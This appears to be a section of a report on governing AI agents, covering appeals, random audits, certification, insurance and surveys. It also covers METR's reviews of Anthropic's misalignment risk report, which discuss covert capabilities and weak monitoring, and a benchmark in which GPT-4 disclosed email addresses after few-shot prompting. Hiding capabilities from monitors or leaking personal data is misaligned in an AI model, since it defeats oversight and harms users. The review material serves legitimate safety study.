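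Appeals can succeed even when the original decision was not a mistake. A doctor may send a test result the insurer had never seen, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. An insurer may also give in because defending a refusal costs more than the treatment. These figures cover refusals by both people and software, so they don't measure how often AI agents go wrong.

A low reversal rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, and it may also mean that the people with the best cases have given up.

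### Checking decisions that nobody contested

In the first example, the imaginary insurer could also check a random sample of the 19,000 refusals that nobody appealed. Reviewing 500 would take 167 hours and turn up about 50 errors. The insurer could then estimate that roughly 7% to 13% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, affecting 1,400 to 2,400 people. It couldn't get that estimate from a thousand appeals, however carefully reviewers decided them.

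In that example, the random check finds as many errors per hour as the appeals do, because people are equally likely to appeal whether the agent was right or wrong. Once clearer reasons help people recognise that they were wrongly refused, appeals find about 1.6 errors an hour, compared with 0.3 for the random check. Spending on refusal letters may therefore improve accuracy more than spending on extra reviewers.

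The largest gain comes from tracing an error to its cause. If 30 of the 50 errors in the sample arose because the agent confused the day and the month on foreign invoices, the same fault probably accounts for about 1,140 of the 1,900 uncontested errors. The insurer can use software to find the claims with foreign invoices and reopen them without waiting for appeals. A single appeal could have exposed the same fault if the reviewer had asked why the agent got the date wrong instead of just correcting it.

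Random checks can't replace appeals, because the reviewer usually has the same file as the agent. If an agent refuses a patient's request because the file lacks a doctor's letter, the refusal will look right to the reviewer too, but the patient knows the letter exists and can say so in an appeal. An appeal also lets people make their case and receive an answer, which they may be owed even if the refusal stands.

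Few people appeal against mistakes in their favour. A claimant whom the agent overpays has little reason to write in, and a supplier who wins an order because the agent misread a price probably won't know. The insurer would have to sample approvals as well as refusals to find these mistakes.

An organisation with 500 hours a month to review an agent's refusals could spend 333 hours answering every appeal and 167 checking a random sample of refusals. Before drawing the first sample, it should decide what error rate would make it suspend the agent's power to refuse. Otherwise, a manager who finds 50 wrong refusals in a sample of 500 may decide that a 10% error rate is acceptable.

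## Audits, certification and evidence of effect

An insurer may have a written policy of suspending its agent whenever a sample contains too many wrong refusals. It needs separate evidence that reviewers draw the sample, that someone outside the company has checked the results, and that fewer claimants lose money they are owed. The table applies the same distinctions to a purchasing rule that a buyer must compare every order above 5,000 euros with the original quotes.

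| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | The approved text, with its date and owner | The buyers may never have read it |
| People follow it | A random sample of orders showing that buyers opened the quotes, or a test with planted errors | Buyers may open the quotes without reading them |
| An outsider has checked it | The outsider's scope, access, method and source of pay | The outsider may have checked only the paperwork |
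| It reduces harm | Fewer overpayments and wrongly rejected suppliers than there would have been without the rule | A better document reader may have caused the fall |

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for 2022 in which 76% of large companies reported making ethical commitments on AI, employing AI ethics staff or publishing ideas on the subject, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% kept an incident log. A company's practices can also go beyond its written policies. One startup worried that raters would overlook its working procedures because it had never turned them into company-wide policies.

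### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO writes the standard for AI management systems but does not issue certificates. A company pays a certification body, which audits it in two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what the standard and its own procedures require. The company must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate.

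The certificate means that auditors found the management system met the standard's requirements, within a stated scope, at the time they examined it. A company could have the department that builds its customer service agent certified and leave out purchasing. A customer should therefore ask for the scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company uses and its reasons for omitting others.

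Auditors work from samples, which can miss common faults. If buyers skip comparing quotes for 5% of large orders, an auditor who examines 20 large orders at random has about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of finding none of the skipped comparisons.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a particular agent is accurate. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company that had properly documented its decision to tolerate 10% wrong refusals might still pass. It also doesn't show that the company obeys the law. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider gains a presumption of conformity by following European standards adopted for that purpose, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

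### Agent standards and insurers

AIUC-1 is a standard written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup that also arranges insurance for agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The accountability requirements are mostly organisational, such as naming who approves changes to the agent, planning for failures and vetting suppliers. An outside auditor reviews the evidence of compliance. The certificate lasts a year, and the certified company has to repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep it.

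These tests can provide direct evidence about an agent's behaviour, which an audit of a management system may not. Somebody first has to turn a named risk into a measurement. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show how their audit firm, Eticas, does this for leaks of personal data, a risk that AIUC-1 also covers. They use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The benchmark placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often the model revealed them:

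- 0% of the time when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure;
- 51% after one example;
- 84% after three.

Eticas grades on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average of 45% would have hidden that the model's protection held only against the simplest request. The grade also depends on where the firm sets its thresholds. A disclosure rate of 60% counts as the most severe level for data that a user has just entered, while 30% counts as the most severe level for data the model memorised in training. Eticas publishes its thresholds for this example but keeps most of the others private, so outsiders could not recalculate most of its grades.

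Insurers have their own reason to examine a company's practices, because they pay when things go wrong. Cyber insurers can compare customers' questionnaire answers with their later claims. The broker Marsh McLennan did this in 2023 and found that organisations which automatically applied secure settings to their computers were more than five times less likely to have an incident. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that apply them are probably careful in many other ways.

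Insurers have much less claims history for agents, so they rely more on testing. Armilla, which began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and can pay out if the model's performance later deteriorates. One of its examples is a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This type of cover would not pay out for an agent that had misread one quote in twenty from the start. Ordinary liability insurance may not pay out either, because Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

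A low number of insurance claims is also weak evidence that an agent does little harm. If a supplier loses an order because of an agent and never learns why, it won't sue, and the insurer will have nothing to pay.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's own models. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them do harm unnoticed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide, treats this claim as the most important. Anthropic also argues that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

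METR, the nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made minor changes but kept all its conclusions.

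The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

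These conclusions are compatible, as a simplified calculation shows. Let $m$ be the chance that a model has dangerous aims, $c$ the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and $f$ the chance that the safeguards then fail:

$$\text{risk} = m \times c \times f$$

If $c$ is one in a thousand, the risk can't exceed one in a thousand, however weak the evidence about aims and safeguards. But the next model may be more capable, and as $c$ rises, the estimate depends more on $m$ and $f$, for which the reviewers found the evidence inadequate.

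Anthropic then expanded METR's access, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). The company also gave them hardware and office space, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the redacted evidence. Readers received a better-informed judgement than in October but could check less of the reasoning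 behind it.

Outside reviewers can accept a company's overall conclusion and still disagree with it on other points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

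Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, some of its employees have close social ties to people at those companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR also cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independent judgement, but it does not give METR authority over Anthropic.

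*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight. An audit needs agreed criteria, and few exist for loss of control over AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. A deployer's rule about comparing quotes is much easier to audit.

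### What surveys report about practice

Most evidence about governance inside ordinary companies comes from the people who run it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms* (2026) draws on interviews with 23 chief data officers or people in similar posts between February and April 2025, and on a one-hour workshop with 31 European chief data officers that September. It concludes that an AI steering committee is currently the most important governance mechanism. It classes clear model ownership and stakeholder management as prerequisites for the committee, and audits, impact assessments and staff training as "hygiene" measures.

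That ranking reflects opinion, since the researchers did not compare outcomes at companies with and without a committee. They chose the interviewees from their own professional network, and people whose job is to run governance may overrate the committees they sit on. The researchers did not record the workshop. One of them is a serving chief data officer, and the group's affiliations include the company DataZen and the University of Manchester.

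The interviews are more useful for the problems interviewees raised. One worried that a steering committee would be slow and powerful enough to hold back innovation, and another feared that collective responsibility would leave no individual to blame. A third thought AI auditing skills were immature at most organisations. When asked about stakeholders, nearly all interviewees named the business, explicitly or implicitly. Only two named customers in connection with changing public expectations.

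IBM's 2026 survey covered more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for harm done by agents, the most common answer was the chief information or technology officer, which only 17% gave. A board can therefore be formally responsible for AI risk while its executives disagree about who would answer for a particular failure.

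Eight in ten executives surveyed said that an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed a governance policy or framework in response, or about 32% of the whole sample. Some of the others may have fixed a technical fault that needed no new policy. Only 13% of respondents required third-party assurance or certification of AI.

IBM conducted the study and sells AI governance software, so it benefits if executives conclude that their governance is lagging. The executives were also describing their own organisations, and although they would know whether the board has a committee, they may not know whether a buyer opens the quotes.

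The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026 by Leon Staufer and colleagues at several universities, examines what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so these figures measure disclosure rather than how much testing developers do. They also concern the companies that build agents, so they provide no evidence on whether staff at organisations that deploy them raise concerns or hear appeals.

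### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare case where a governance requirement can be compared with what employers did in response. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

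For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The title refers to a flaw in the law that makes these figures hard to interpret. An employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially" assists a decision, and doesn't have to publish that conclusion. The other 373 employers may have used no such tool, decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or broken the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The study therefore establishes that a job seeker would rarely find the information the law was meant to provide, but not that 95% of employers violated the law.

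The published audits don't represent hiring tools in general, because tools with better results are more likely to appear in them. The law requires employers to publish the ratio between groups' selection rates but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit reveals a large disparity has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law never applied.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff failed to route 75% of them correctly.

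The department's count of two complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants who don't know that software has screened them are unlikely to complain about it, and those who do know may not get through when they call.

### Whether these practices reduce harm

No published study has measured whether stronger governance of AI agents leads organisations to cause less harm. A finding that certified companies have fewer incidents would not settle this, because safer companies may be more likely to seek certification.

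Let $Y_1$ be a company's number of incidents with certification and $Y_0$ its number without, and let $C$ be 1 for companies that get certified and 0 for the rest. The observed difference then has two parts:

$$E[Y_1 \mid C{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid C{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid C{=}1]}_{\text{effect of certification}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid C{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid C{=}0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Suppose certified companies average 2 incidents a year and others average 5. If the certified companies would have averaged 2 without certification, certification did not reduce their incidents, and the whole gap is due to selection.

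Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that companies can be certified against, much as they can against ISO/IEC 42001. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to become certified, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is encouraging for management-system standards, but harms from AI agents, such as misjudging a supplier, are harder to count than workplace injuries.

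Random assignment removes the selection problem. California's workplace safety regulator inspected some workplaces at random, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compare them with similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. These inspectors could impose fines, which private certification bodies can't.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors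 were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution. A deployer that hires its own certification body is in a similar position to the plants that chose and paid their own auditors, although accreditation may limit the problem.

Voluntary programmes without penalties have a poorer record. King and Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

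A practice that works in one place may fail when organisations are required to adopt it. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that after eight hospitals around the world began using a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required hospitals to use such checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals there and found no significant fall in deaths or complications, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations it was meant to prompt. The earlier study also had no control group, so other improvements might account for part of its result.

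Some of the closest evidence on the effect of audits, for AI of any kind, comes from public audits. In 2018, researchers published error rates for three companies' facial analysis software, which performed worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) retested the products and found that errors for that group had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Publicity probably helped, but the companies knew which test they had failed, and a lower error rate on that test does not show that the software harmed fewer people.

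Reporting bias could make a useful practice look harmful, because staff in better-run teams may report more of their errors, as Edmondson concluded about hospital units. A study should therefore use a measure that doesn't depend on whether staff speak up, such as overpayments found when the finance department checks invoices against quotes.

Rare harms are also hard to study because they require so much data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each of two randomly assigned groups needs about

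$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

orders. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 orders and a new review procedure halves that rate, the company needs about 47,000 orders in each group. At 200 orders a week, the experiment would take nine years, and the agent would have changed many times before it ended. For a common error, such as a misread price in 2% of orders, the same company could detect a fall to 1% in about 23 weeks.
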